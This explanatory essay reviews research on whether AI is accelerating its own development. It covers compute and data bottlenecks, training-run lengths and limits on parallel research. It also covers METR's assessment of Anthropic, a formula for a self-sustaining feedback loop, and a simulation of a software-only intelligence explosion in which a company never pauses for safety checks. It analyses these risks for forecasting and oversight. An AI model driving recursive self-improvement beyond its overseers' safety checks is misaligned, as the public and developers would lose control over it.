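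Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and measuring how much the researchers improve algorithms. They also want to test whether methods that work in small training runs still work in large ones. Whitfill and Wu plan to run randomised trials, but in a September 2026 paper, they, Cunningham and others still listed such trials among the data they hoped AI companies would provide. They suggest saving money by using AI researchers instead of human teams.

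A still cheaper option in the same paper is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. The answers would probably not settle the matter, because few managers could tell the possible effects apart. If compute has a two-thirds share, doubling the researchers speeds up research by 26 percent at σ = 1 and by 20 percent at σ = 0.5. With ten times the researchers, research becomes 2.2 times as fast at σ = 1 and 1.4 times as fast at σ = 0.5, so a useful experiment would have to vary the inputs a great deal.

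AI agents make such experiments easier to run. *RSIGym* (2026) describes a test environment in which an agent draws on a total budget to generate data, train models and evaluate them. Researchers can change the budget while keeping the problem the same. *TasteVal* (2026) keeps the budget fixed. One AI system chooses experiments and another runs them, and they share 40 hours on a single Nvidia H100 chip. If one system's choices lead to better results than another's in the same 40 hours, the difference shows how much computing time good choices can save.

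*Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) reports that when the same coding agent and model repeated a task, the runs that used more of their compute budget tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.55 across 312 runs. All 95 runs that used less than a quarter of the budget still completed the full 40 experiments, but with methods that needed less compute. These results fit the view that larger experiments are more informative, but the agents chose how much compute to use, so an agent may have used more because its search was going well.

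These experiments are also far smaller than research on leading models. They can show whether an agent uses a small budget well, but not whether what it finds will still work in a model trained with a million times the compute. Ho and Whitfill point out that testing this directly requires a training run at the largest scale, which only a few companies can afford.

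## Data, physical experiments and elapsed time

A company with plenty of chips and AI researchers could still run short of facts about the world, or have to wait. After a workshop on intelligence explosions, the futurist Anders Sandberg asked a mailing list what would most limit how fast intelligence can amplify itself, and he listed seven possible limits. The AI researchers Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel co-wrote a reply to each. They asked whether a system with human-level intelligence could become 100 or 1,000 times as intelligent.

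| Possible limit | Reply |
|---|---|
| Economic growth | Governments would pay for a working human-level system even in a stagnant economy |
| Investment | A working system would attract plenty of it |
| Gathering empirical information | Better researchers would find faster experiments |
| Complexity of software | The system could leave its software alone and move to faster hardware |
| Demand for hardware | If the system needs a supercomputer, only the early stages will be slow |
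| Bandwidth | Research has many parts that AI systems can work on separately |
| Delays from the speed of light | Signals in the brain are so slow that electronics could be a thousand times faster |

The reply about software relies on the reply about empirical information, because developing faster hardware takes physical experiments. Loosemore and Goertzel give the example of chip researchers who must wait for a silicon crystal to grow. A more intelligent researcher might learn the same thing from a quick experiment on a tiny sample. They admit that nobody can know in advance which experiments allow such shortcuts. But research laboratories today complain about a shortage of good scientists, not about how slowly nature works. They argue that it would be a strange coincidence if laboratories were also already running experiments as fast as possible.

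This argument shows that experiments can become faster, but not by how much. Suppose a project takes 20 months of thinking and four months of waiting for results. The researchers will say they need more scientists, but even infinitely fast thinking would make the project only six times as fast. To make it 1,000 times as fast, they would also have to cut the four months of waiting to less than a day.

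### Data that a computer can check

Much of the empirical information for an AI system is training data. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of data shortage. A company may need more data of a kind it already has, better demonstrations of the same skills, or data on skills its collection doesn't cover.

Text from the internet is the clearest case of a slowly growing input. Chan and colleagues report that its supply will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028. In *AI in 2030*, Epoch AI is more optimistic about data as a whole and considers it feasible for the current growth to continue until 2030. The two forecasts are compatible if companies can produce other data themselves.

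In mathematics and programming, AI models already generate some of their own training data. A model attempts a problem many times, a proof checker or test suite marks the attempts, and the model trains on the successful ones. If it solves a type of problem once in a hundred attempts, a hundred attempts at each of a million such problems will yield about a million correct solutions. This takes a lot of computing power but no human experts. A better model can solve harder problems, so the supply of useful examples grows as models improve.

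Chan and colleagues think much of AI research has the same advantage, since an agent can change a training method and soon see whether the model improves. In biology the feedback is often slower, less reliable and more expensive.

### Records of real work

Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* reports the argument that a lack of data could slow AI progress beyond code and mathematics. Tom Reed, a former researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, argues that even AI research depends on skills that people learn from experience, such as running an enormous computing cluster or coordinating dozens of projects. Much of this knowledge exists only in people's heads. Reed imagines every employee of the chip manufacturer TSMC wearing a camera and describing their work aloud. He suspects that the company would first need months of recordings, that the first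 attempt to train AI on them would fail, and that such delays would add several years.

Models can practise some of these skills in artificial environments, which are like video games with tasks and scores. Peter McIntyre, whose company builds these environments for leading AI developers, says that a shortage of human experts severely limits production. His company needs people who are very good at attacking AI systems, and few are available to hire. AI models can't easily replace these experts, because a model that doesn't understand a messy real-world job can't produce realistic examples of it.

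AI companies spend billions of dollars a year on data from outside suppliers. According to Transformer, some people guess that companies also use about 20 percent of their computing power to generate data. These figures show that good data is scarce now and that money can buy more of it. They don't show how quickly the supply would grow if AI systems did most of the work.

Forethought is more hopeful about recordings. If 1,000 people in an occupation recorded their screens and wore cameras for four months, they would produce over 300 years of experience. Whether that is enough depends on sample efficiency, which is how much a system learns from a given amount of data. If a person needs three years to learn the job, a system that needs 100 times as much experience could just about learn it from the recordings, but one that needs 1,000 times as much would require 3,000 years of experience,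 or ten times as many recordings.

Human learning shows that much higher sample efficiency is possible. A teenager learns to drive with about 20 hours of practice, many orders of magnitude less than Waymo needed for its self-driving cars. Forethought expects superhuman AI researchers to find a learning method at least as efficient as human learning. It also expects such a method to work outside the data centre, because learning methods transfer to new fields better than trained models do. A network trained on chess cannot play Go, but AlphaZero's learning method worked for both games, and the Transformer works for images and sound as well as text.

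These examples support only half of the argument. AlphaZero's method transferred between games, but it needed 44 million games to learn chess, so a method can work in many fields and still need huge amounts of data in each. Forethought itself says it is unclear how much the sample efficiency of training language models has improved.

Companies may also refuse to share records of their work, because competitors could then use an AI system trained on them. Forethought thinks that AI developers could offer a very high price, or promise to use the resulting system only for the company that supplied the data. It guesses that in competitive industries AI would learn most jobs within a year of a software-only explosion. Records of real work in most occupations will therefore grow slowly unless companies deliberately collect them, and AI will need fewer of them only if its sample efficiency rises.

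### Whether better algorithms make data go further

A software-only explosion would need only enough data for AI to learn AI research, not every occupation. Forethought also argues that the amount of data would not have to grow, because better algorithms achieve the same capability with less compute and less data. Experiments can reuse the same data, too.

However, the measurements behind this argument are mostly of compute, and Forethought concedes that a large part of the measured gains may have come from better data. Gundlach's estimate for algorithms, with data and model size held fixed, was only 1.6-fold a year, which on a logarithmic scale is 43 percent of the overall threefold annual gain. If the returns to research, *r*, fell in the same proportion, a value of 1.9 would become 0.8, below the threshold for acceleration. The estimate doesn't separate the effect of data from that of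 model size. Forethought makes a similar calculation, in which *r* falls by half, but counts the effect as a compute bottleneck, though an explosion would be just as unlikely if the effect were attributed to data.

Forethought expects data to cause two other delays. The first comes from the need for better data. Companies now improve their data by filtering out bad examples and paying experts for good ones. Once AI systems are better than the experts, the systems will have to produce better examples than any that exist, for instance by thinking about each one for a long time.

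Forethought calls the second delay a paradigm tax. Models can work with the Transformer partly because people have written millions of tutorials, discussions and programs about it. If an AI system invents a replacement, no such material will exist, and a model that learns inefficiently will not master the new method from a few papers. AI systems can write the missing material, but that takes computing power, and models often learn less from only AI-written data than from data that includes some human writing.

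Forethought argues that these problems slow each step by about the same proportion and therefore do not stop acceleration. If three successive doublings of efficiency would have taken 12, 9 and 6.8 months, and each takes 50 percent longer, they will take 18, 13.5 and 10.1 months, so the steps still become shorter. But if the slowdown compounds, multiplying the first time by 1.5, the second by 2.25 and the third by 3.4, the doublings will take 18, 20 and 23 months, and progress will slow. Forethought gives a reason to expect a constant proportion but does not measure it. It would be surprised if data made an intelligence explosion take more than twice as long, though it thinks a lack of data could significantly delay the automation of AI research in the first place.

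### Where physical experiments are unavoidable

Much of AI research is done entirely on computers, where researchers write code, train test models and measure the results. A software-only intelligence explosion can therefore proceed without physical experiments, unless it first requires skills that AI systems can learn only from the physical world.

Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* describes a separate feedback loop for improving hardware, in which AI does the research and design work of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. AI can design a new chip in software, but a manufacturer still has to produce it and find out how many copies work. Larger data centres also take longer to plan and build. According to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year.

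Some questions in biology are about what happens over time, so answering them requires waiting. A trial of whether a drug prevents a relapse for two years takes at least two years, no matter who designs it. A blood test that predicted relapses could shorten later trials, but researchers would first need patient records to show that its predictions were reliable. The same AI system could therefore transform software within months but take much longer to transform medicine.

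More engineers can speed up only part of the work in robotics. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) gives the example of a robot factory whose engineers want to produce robots faster. They have to find a possible improvement, install it and test it, usually several times over. If these steps take two, six and four weeks respectively, and the factory needs five rounds, the project takes 60 weeks. With unlimited engineers, finding improvements might take almost no time, but the five rounds of installing and testing would still take 50 weeks.

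An accurate simulator of the production line would help far more. If the engineers could complete the first four rounds in the simulator, at one day each, and then install and test only the final design, the project would take less than 11 weeks. But someone has to build the simulator from measurements of the real line, and it may leave something out, such as how quickly a new gripper wears down. In that case, a second round in the factory would add ten weeks. Simulation reduces the number of physical rounds, but shortening the ones that remain requires faster ways of installing equipment, perhaps including better robots.

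Research needs fewer physical experiments as AI improves, because more capable AI systems build better simulators and choose better tests. Experiments become unnecessary only in fields where people already understand the physical world well enough to calculate the answer. Chan and colleagues accept that even AI systems far better than people at everything might not greatly accelerate technology, because experiments, supply chains and regulation take time.

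### Why a training run takes months

Even inside a data centre, some work has to happen in order. A language model learns through a long series of small adjustments to its internal numbers, each calculated from the result of the one before. Extra chips can process more text for each adjustment, but beyond a certain point more text hardly improves the adjustment. Adding chips also increases the amount of data they have to exchange.

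Suppose a training run consists of a million adjustments, each of which takes five seconds, including one second for chips to exchange results. The run takes 58 days. If unlimited chips reduced the other four seconds to nothing, it would still take nearly 12 days. Shortening it further would require faster connections between the chips or a method that needs fewer adjustments.

Companies have trained larger models by using more chips and running them for longer. The original Transformer trained on eight chips for 12 hours in 2017. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, trained on about 16,000 chips for about two months. That is 2,000 times as many chips for roughly 120 times as long. Using data on 38 large language models, Epoch AI found that training time has grown by about 40% a year since 2020. Longer runs have contributed about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018.

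The length of training runs cannot keep growing for long, because a company that starts later can use better algorithms and chips. Epoch AI assumes that algorithms improve threefold a year and that the computing power a dollar buys grows 1.35-fold, which together make each dollar's worth of training about four times as effective every year. A company that wants the best possible model by a certain date must therefore choose between a longer run and a later start. If the run lasts *T* years, its value is proportional to *T*·4.05^(−*T*), which is highest when *T* is 1/ln 4.05, or 8.6 months. If the current trend continues, Epoch AI expects the longest runs to reach this limit around 2027.

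The same formula implies that faster research makes long training runs less attractive. If algorithms improved ten times as fast, the best length for a run would fall to about 32 days. Companies therefore choose training time partly according to how fast algorithms and other factors are improving, unlike the time a crystal takes to grow.

### Shortening a three-month cycle

Training a leading model takes about three months, and companies have typically released such models one to two years apart. Suppose a company spends nine months on research and then three months on training, so each generation takes a year. Suppose AI then makes the research ten times faster, cutting it to 0.9 months. The table shows how long a generation takes after various further changes.

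| Further change | Training time (months) | Whole cycle (months) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 3.9 |
| Research for the next model continues during training | 3 | 3.0 |
| One doubling of efficiency used to shorten training | 1.5 | 2.4 |
| Three doublings of efficiency used to shorten training | 0.4 | 1.3 |
| A week of further training for the existing model instead of a new one | 0.2 | 1.1 |

Without further changes, research is ten times as fast, but progress is only about three times as fast. Doing research while a model trains helps a little, though the researchers then have to work without that model. Efficiency gains can shorten training much further, but the company gives up the more capable model it could have trained in the full three months.

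Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates how much this sacrifice slows acceleration. Without it, software efficiency must double about five times for the pace of progress to double. Halving the company's training time requires a sixth doubling, so acceleration takes only about 20 percent longer. In a more extreme scenario, where one doubling of efficiency would otherwise double the pace, retraining raises the number to two and so slows acceleration much more.

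This calculation assumes that companies shorten their training runs gradually as research speeds up. Forethought also modelled a company that automates its research suddenly, while training still takes 100 days. If software has to double three times for the pace to double, the model reaches infinite efficiency after five months without retraining and 16 months with it. If the first training run takes 30 days instead of 100, it reaches that point in ten months with retraining. Waiting for training causes only part of the delay, because the version with retraining also moves half of the computing power from research to training.

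Training an existing model further could avoid most of the delay, and so could better tools or cheaper ways of running it. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far such improvements can go. Once they run out, the company has to train a new model.

Ord uses "generation time" to mean the length of one round of the feedback loop. It varies widely, since improving the software that lets a model use tools takes far less time than developing faster chips. Ord proves that capability can rise to infinity at a definite date only if the generation time shrinks towards zero fast enough, for example by halving each round. If every round takes at least a week, at most 52 fit into a year, and capability stays finite no matter how much each round achieves.

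If each round of AI improvement takes some minimum time, capability cannot become infinite in a finite time, but it can still grow explosively. Suppose each round adds the square of the current capability. Starting from 2, capability rises to 6, then 42, then 1,806, and then more than 3 million. At three months per round, those four rounds would take a year.

### How many researchers can work at once

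In the models of research discussed so far, a company can reach any speed of progress with enough researchers. In Jones's equation, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion whether the company starts with a hundred or a trillion. Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, finds this implausible. Some experiments depend on the results of others, and researchers have to divide up the work, avoid repeating it and combine what they find. This limits how many can work productively at the same time.

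He therefore adds another input, which he calls parallelization technology. It includes everything that lets more researchers work at once, such as software for coordinating teams of AI agents. Effective research then equals the smaller of the research effort available and the amount that current technology can use at the same time.

For a numerical illustration, suppose each doubling of software quality makes the next doubling twice as hard. It also quadruples the research effort available, because there are twice as many AI researchers and each is twice as productive. The ceiling on useful effort applies from the start, and the first doubling takes 12 months. Trammell's three cases then look like this:

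| Case | Growth in the ceiling per software doubling | First four doublings (months) |
|---|---|---|
| The ceiling keeps up with research effort | 4× | 12, 6, 3, 1.5 |
| It rises faster than software quality but more slowly than effort | 2.8× | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2 |
| It rises only as fast as software quality | 2× | 12, 12, 12, 12 |

The first two cases lead to an explosion, though a slower one in the second. In the third, growth remains exponential, and the additional researchers are useless. If the ceiling rose only 1.5-fold per doubling, progress would slow, with successive doublings taking 12, 16, 21 and 28 months. The supply of researchers is the same in every case, so the cases cannot be distinguished using estimates of *r* based on the past. Trammell thinks a lack of researchers has usually been the more important limit until now. If so, the historical data contain little information about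 the ceiling.

Loosemore and Goertzel expected research to split easily into separate parts. AI systems have some advantages in working this way, because new copies can start with the same knowledge and share code and results without years of training. Trammell expects replacing human researchers with AI to raise the ceiling a great deal, but perhaps only once. Copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. But developers may eventually be able to make AI teams more varied than human ones, and more intelligent researchers could speed up progress even if their number stayed the same.

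Parallelization technology thus improves as AI becomes more capable, since AI researchers can work on improving it, but nobody has measured how fast. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and comparing how far each group gets in a fixed time. The results would show at what size extra agents begin to duplicate each other's work. Repeating the test with better coordination software would show how quickly that size can grow.

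## Whether AI now speeds up its own development enough to sustain itself

By late 2026, AI systems were doing enough work inside AI companies for researchers to start measuring how much AI speeds up its own development. In September, Cunningham and colleagues published a formula for how strong this feedback loop has to be to sustain itself. In November, METR published evidence from inside Anthropic on how fast the company's models were improving.

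### The condition for self-sustaining acceleration

Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score for each model that combines its results on many benchmarks. They treat the loop as three steps and multiply the strengths of the steps. AI progress is self-sustaining if:

*r* × *u* × *c* > 1

Here *r* is the returns to research, *u* is the proportional gain in research effort from a one-point rise in AI's ECI, and *c* measures how much ECI rises when algorithms become more efficient.

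They set *c* at about 6.5, so a 1 percent gain in efficiency adds 0.065 ECI points and a doubling adds about 4.5. They derive this figure from how ECI rises with training compute, assuming better algorithms have the same effect as more compute. They set *r* at 1 because algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled each year and they assume research effort has too.

A 1 percent rise in efficiency adds 0.065 ECI points. If each point raises research effort by 15.4 percent, effort rises by 1 percent, and with *r* at 1 this eventually raises efficiency by another 1 percent. Progress is therefore self-sustaining if each point raises research effort by more than about 15 percent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met this condition if switching to the newer model had made its research 15 percent more productive.

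Cunningham and colleagues have almost no direct evidence about *u*, so their estimate is rough. It starts in February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and nobody had clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than that model, and Anthropic's staff have since reported that Claude Mythos Preview, a similarly recent model, makes them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9 percent per point, which is below the threshold. At that rate, the product of the three terms is 0.56, so a 1 percent gain in efficiency leads to a further gain of only 0.56 percent.

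That answer depends on uncertain inputs. If efficiency grew tenfold a year, Anson Ho's best guess, while research effort tripled, *r* would be 2.1 and the threshold 7 percent, so the loop would already sustain itself. If efficiency tripled but research effort grew ninefold, *r* would be 0.5 and the threshold 31 percent. Effort may well have grown faster than Cunningham and colleagues assume, because companies now use far more AI in research. They also expect *u* to rise, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

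### Why another estimate finds a wider gap

The writer Naam is more sceptical. In a guest essay for the blog Noahpinion, written before METR published its assessment of Anthropic, he estimated that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, compared with 1.8 times on Cunningham and colleagues' figures.

Naam relies partly on OpenAI's data about its own research tasks. On tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, OpenAI's models succeeded without human help 86 percent of the time. Their success rate was 80 percent on tasks of about 15 minutes, and the task length they could handle at that rate was no greater in July 2026 than for January through July overall. In METR's coding tests, Mythos Preview succeeded 80 percent of the time on tasks that would take a person three hours. Naam concludes that real research is at least ten times harder for AI than benchmarks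 suggest, though he acknowledges that the tasks are not the same.

These figures are a good reason to doubt that AI could soon run research alone. They are weaker evidence of how much AI helps, because an agent that needs a minute of advice may still save a researcher an hour.

The size of the gap depends mostly on *u*. Cunningham and colleagues use the fourfold gain that staff reported, which they consider very likely too high, and apply it to all research effort. But staff are only part of that effort. Researchers' pay makes up about a third of the cost of developing a model, according to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite. If the gain applies only to that third, and σ is 1, research effort rises by a factor of 1.6, or 3 percent per point.

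They also describe a way to estimate *u* without asking staff. Research from 2023 implies that one more ECI point is worth about as much as running 15 to 30 percent more copies of an AI system. If 10 percent of research spending goes on running these systems, one more point raises research effort by 1.5 to 3 percent. Even if a point is worth 30 percent more copies, running AI systems would have to take up about half of research spending to reach the threshold. The 10 percent is illustrative, because no company publishes this share.

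| Basis for *u* | Gain in research effort per ECI point | How much stronger the loop must be |
|---|---|---|
| Fourfold gain, applied to all research | 9% | 1.8× |
| Fourfold gain, applied to a third of research | 3% | 5× |
| Value of extra copies, with 10% of spending on running AI | 1.5–3% | 5–10× |

The same formula therefore gives a gap as wide as Naam's under more cautious assumptions about how much AI contributes. All three rows are compatible with what outsiders know, so the difference between the two estimates is not strong evidence that either is wrong.

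### Growth spurts

The formula describes the loop at one moment, and its terms can change. In a growth spurt, the loop weakens once AI has improved one part of model development so much that the other parts limit further progress.

A spurt can end early. Cunningham and colleagues give an example of two processes, only one of which AI can improve. Suppose each uses half of the compute at first, the loop starts out twice as strong as the condition requires, and λ and β are both 1 in Jones's equation. Overall progress then accelerates only until the improved process is 1.5 times as efficient as it was at the start, when total compute use has fallen by a sixth. Progress is by then just 11 percent faster than at the start, and it slows down afterward.

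A spurt can also end because a process has little room for improvement. If a program already uses a chip at 50 percent of its capacity, better code can at most double its speed. Other kinds of algorithm have improved by several orders of magnitude and may keep improving at that scale.

Code for running models faster is easy to check, so AI may improve it quickly, whereas testing a new network architecture may take large experiments. Cunningham and colleagues also note that AI agents working alone seem to reach diminishing returns quickly when they optimise algorithms. Whether a company's progress is accelerating briefly or for longer therefore depends on which parts of its research AI has sped up, and companies rarely disclose this.

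### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside study so far of AI speeding up its own development. The work ran from 12 August to 29 October. According to the extracts thezvi quotes, Anthropic gave METR test scores for unreleased models, historical data on algorithmic efficiency, figures on staff and training compute, and records of how much it spent running AI agents. METR also interviewed about 15 employees. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive, and METR did not have unrestricted access to the company's systems or unreleased models, as Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*.

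METR's main measure was Anthropic's own version of ECI. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate includes models that Anthropic has not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of them, which finished training between July and October 2026.

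Other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, according to Lorica, and the estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other companies. This may be because Anthropic's competitors have sped up less, or because Anthropic was improving unusually slowly before. METR lists the second possibility as a reason it may have overestimated the acceleration. Overall, METR judges that progress has roughly doubled in speed since the period from March 2024 to October 2025, but it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

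The confidence interval understates the uncertainty because it covers only one way of analysing one company's scores. Most of the estimates still point to some acceleration.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. This implies that the rest of Anthropic's research sped up by more than its overall progress did. For example, suppose training compute grew 4.5-fold a year throughout, while efficiency, including better data and post-training, at first grew threefold a year. For scores to rise 1.9 times as fast, efficiency would have to grow about 31-fold a year, or three times as fast on a logarithmic scale.

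METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI, according to Lorica, but thinks other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. One possible cause is a change in how companies trained their models. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and credited it to reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. People could have developed reasoning models without help from AI, so acceleration alone does not prove that AI is strongly speeding up its own development.

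METR found, with low confidence, that none of four inputs (algorithmic ideas, training compute, experimental compute and data) would be a clear bottleneck within twelve months. This is the most direct evidence against both arguments about scarce inputs. But a company can avoid a chip shortage for a year by buying more chips, which would not be possible in a software-only explosion.

Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the report, and it removed most of the key evidence. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe the kinds of evidence removed. It warned that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust METR's judgement more than they should. Sam McCandlish of Anthropic defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat published, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show competitors how to speed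 up too.

The index's scores come mostly from well-specified tasks whose answers are easy to check. METR is less sure how much the improvement of Anthropic's models has sped up on broader and vaguer tasks. Cunningham and colleagues allow for this by distinguishing narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which are useful in the rest of the economy. Narrow capabilities could keep accelerating while broad ones lag, perhaps for lack of data. But a narrow system might discover a way to learn from much less data, which would help with broad capabilities too.

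### Other measures of AI's contribution

Anthropic's staff report much larger gains than METR measured. The Indian Express describes informal polls and interviews in which employees using the best internal model said on average that they were about 12 times as productive as without AI. That was double the figure they had given for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

There are good reasons not to take these numbers literally. METR (2026) concluded that a similar survey in an earlier Anthropic risk report provided little evidence about overall risk, because the sample was small, the questions were coarse and badly framed, and people find it hard to judge their own productivity gains. Even accurate answers would not show how much faster research goes, because staff can work faster while their experiments take just as long.

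Anthropic reported that its engineers merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In a note for METR (2026), Thomas Kwa argued that this probably means AI coding agents have more than doubled what each researcher achieves. His argument uses the elasticity of substitution, σ, between coding and other work. If researchers originally spent half their time coding and σ is 1, coding must have become eight times as fast to produce eight times the code, and each researcher achieves 2.8 times as much. If σ is instead 0.5, people move most of the saved time to other work, so coding must have become 23 times as fast, and each researcher achieves 2.7 times as much.

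The result hardly depends on σ, which makes it more useful than most estimates of this kind. But it assumes that a line of code does as much as it did before. If AI writes longer programs for the same purpose, the true gain is smaller.

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1 percent in February. People still supervise this work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. Naam adds that AI collaborates on or leads more than 90 percent of the tasks on Anthropic's chart but completes none entirely on its own. If the work Claude leads took people no time and nothing else changed, research would be 1.35 times as fast. To double the pace, AI would also have to help a great deal with the remaining 74 percent.

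Anthropic also compared its models' research decisions with those of its own researchers. Cunningham and colleagues report that Mythos Preview made the better decision 64 percent of the time in April 2026, compared with 50 percent for models from 2025. This is some evidence that AI systems are acquiring research taste, but choosing well at one point in a project that people have planned is easier than planning the project.

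OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. Companies would not use chips this way unless they expected the models to be worth more than the experiments those chips could have run. The share must have started at 1 percent or less, and it can't keep growing at this rate because it can't exceed 100 percent.

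A better test would be whether researchers are discovering more. METR's *Notes* lists an August 2026 study by Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush that looks for such an increase in public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms. Counting discoveries doesn't rely on staff's opinions of their own work or on a company's choice of benchmarks. But all three fields have unusually good ways to evaluate results, and discoveries can also increase because more people are looking or companies are spending more on the search.

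### A doubled pace and a self-sustaining one

METR's estimate is consistent with Cunningham and colleagues' finding that the loop is too weak to sustain itself, because a loop well below that threshold can still double the pace of progress. If a 1 percent gain in efficiency leads to a further 0.5 percent, then 0.25 percent and so on, the total gain approaches 2 percent.

In their model, if the loop's three terms multiply to 0.5, progress eventually becomes twice as fast as it would be without AI's help. At 0.8 it becomes five times as fast, and at 0.9 ten times. Their estimate of 0.56 implies a pace 2.3 times as fast, slightly above what METR measured. Below 1, the faster pace continues only while staff, chips and other outside inputs keep growing, and progress would gradually slow down if they stopped. At 1 or above, progress would keep speeding up even if those inputs stopped growing.

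A single improvement in how a company does research has an even weaker effect. Suppose a company's research effort triples every year, which makes efficiency triple every year too. The company then triples its effort once more by giving all its researchers AI agents. With λ and β both 1, algorithmic progress is at first three times as fast as before. It is 1.6 times as fast after six months and only 1.3 times as fast after a year, because the company has used up the easier ideas sooner. Anthropic's faster pace has lasted about a year, so a single improvement is unlikely to explain it. Several improvements in a row could explain it, and so could steady growth in the number of agents.

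METR compared average speeds before and after October 2025, which gives a single ratio and cannot show whether the speed is still rising. METR did see signs that some growth rates had increased further in recent months, and it lists this as a reason it may have underestimated the acceleration. Even a rising speed would not show whether AI speeds up its own development enough to sustain itself, because Anthropic's outside inputs were also growing.

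The staff polls allow a rough check on *u*. Reported productivity doubled between Mythos 5 and the best internal model. Growth of 4.5-fold in compute and threefold in efficiency implies that ECI rose by 17 points a year before the acceleration. If so, it would now rise by about 32 points a year, or 8 points in three months. A doubling over 8 points is a gain of 9 percent per point, the same as Cunningham and colleagues' estimate for the earlier period. If the two models were less than 4.5 points apart, the gain per point would exceed the threshold. The productivity figures are informal guesses, so the calculation is too crude to show whether *u* is above or below the threshold.

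### Responses to the assessment

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the company meets it if capabilities improve, or seem likely to improve, twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and if AI is a plausible cause. Anthropic wrote in a filing for its planned sale of shares that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra thinks it already has. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted report.

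The answer depends partly on the baseline. METR compared recent progress with the average from March 2024 to October 2025, but the policy uses the fastest sustained rate. If Anthropic's models improved unusually slowly in those months, a ratio of 1.9 could be some way short of what the policy requires. The threshold also concerns only the speed of progress, so a company can cross it even if its feedback loop is too weak to sustain itself.

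METR also reviewed Anthropic's August risk report in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR as saying that the public version of the August report "overall understates" the acceleration.

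McCandlish wrote on 5 November that he agreed with many of METR's conclusions, though he found it hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks, including where it stood relative to the policy's thresholds. Another estimate of overall speed would not be enough to help settle whether the loop can sustain itself, and the most useful figure would be how much more a research team achieves with each new model when its staff and chips stay the same.

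## What bottlenecks do to forecasts of an intelligence explosion

Suppose AI has doubled the pace of AI progress at a company, roughly as METR estimated for Anthropic. What happens next depends on which inputs run short. The table sketches four possible outcomes. It measures progress in years at the old rate, so five years without AI's help would count as 5.

| Outcome | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Total |
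|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No lasting speed-up | 2 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1 | 6.7 |
| A higher but steady rate | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| A spurt that ends at a ceiling | 2 | 4 | 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 10 |
| Continued acceleration | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 62 |

If AI's help is a one-off gain, the speed-up fades because ideas keep getting harder to find. If AI's help keeps growing but the feedback loop is too weak to sustain itself, progress stays faster as long as outside inputs keep growing.

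A spurt ends when AI needs more of an essential input that it can neither produce nor replace. In this example, software has reached its limit by the fourth year, so further progress comes only from growth in computing power, which accounted for half of the earlier progress.

All four outcomes look the same in the first year, so a measured doubling cannot distinguish between them. The steady rate and the spurt reach the same total after five years, but the spurt reaches nine-tenths of it in the first three. Forecasters therefore have to rely on assumptions about inputs. Some assume a fixed number of chips, some expect better judgement to replace experiments, and some think AI will need far more computing power than anyone can soon supply.

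### A simulation with a fixed stock of chips

Davidson and Houlden (2025) simulate a software-only explosion in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* The simulation begins when a company deploys AI that can do all of its research. The company replaces each human researcher with 30 AI systems of equal ability that think 30 times as fast, so its cognitive labour rises 900-fold. Its computing power stays constant, and it never pauses to check that its systems are safe.

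The simulation then draws four numbers at random from these ranges:

| Number | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| Returns to research, *r*, with compute fixed | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the best possible software, in years of recent AI progress | 6 | 11 | 16 |
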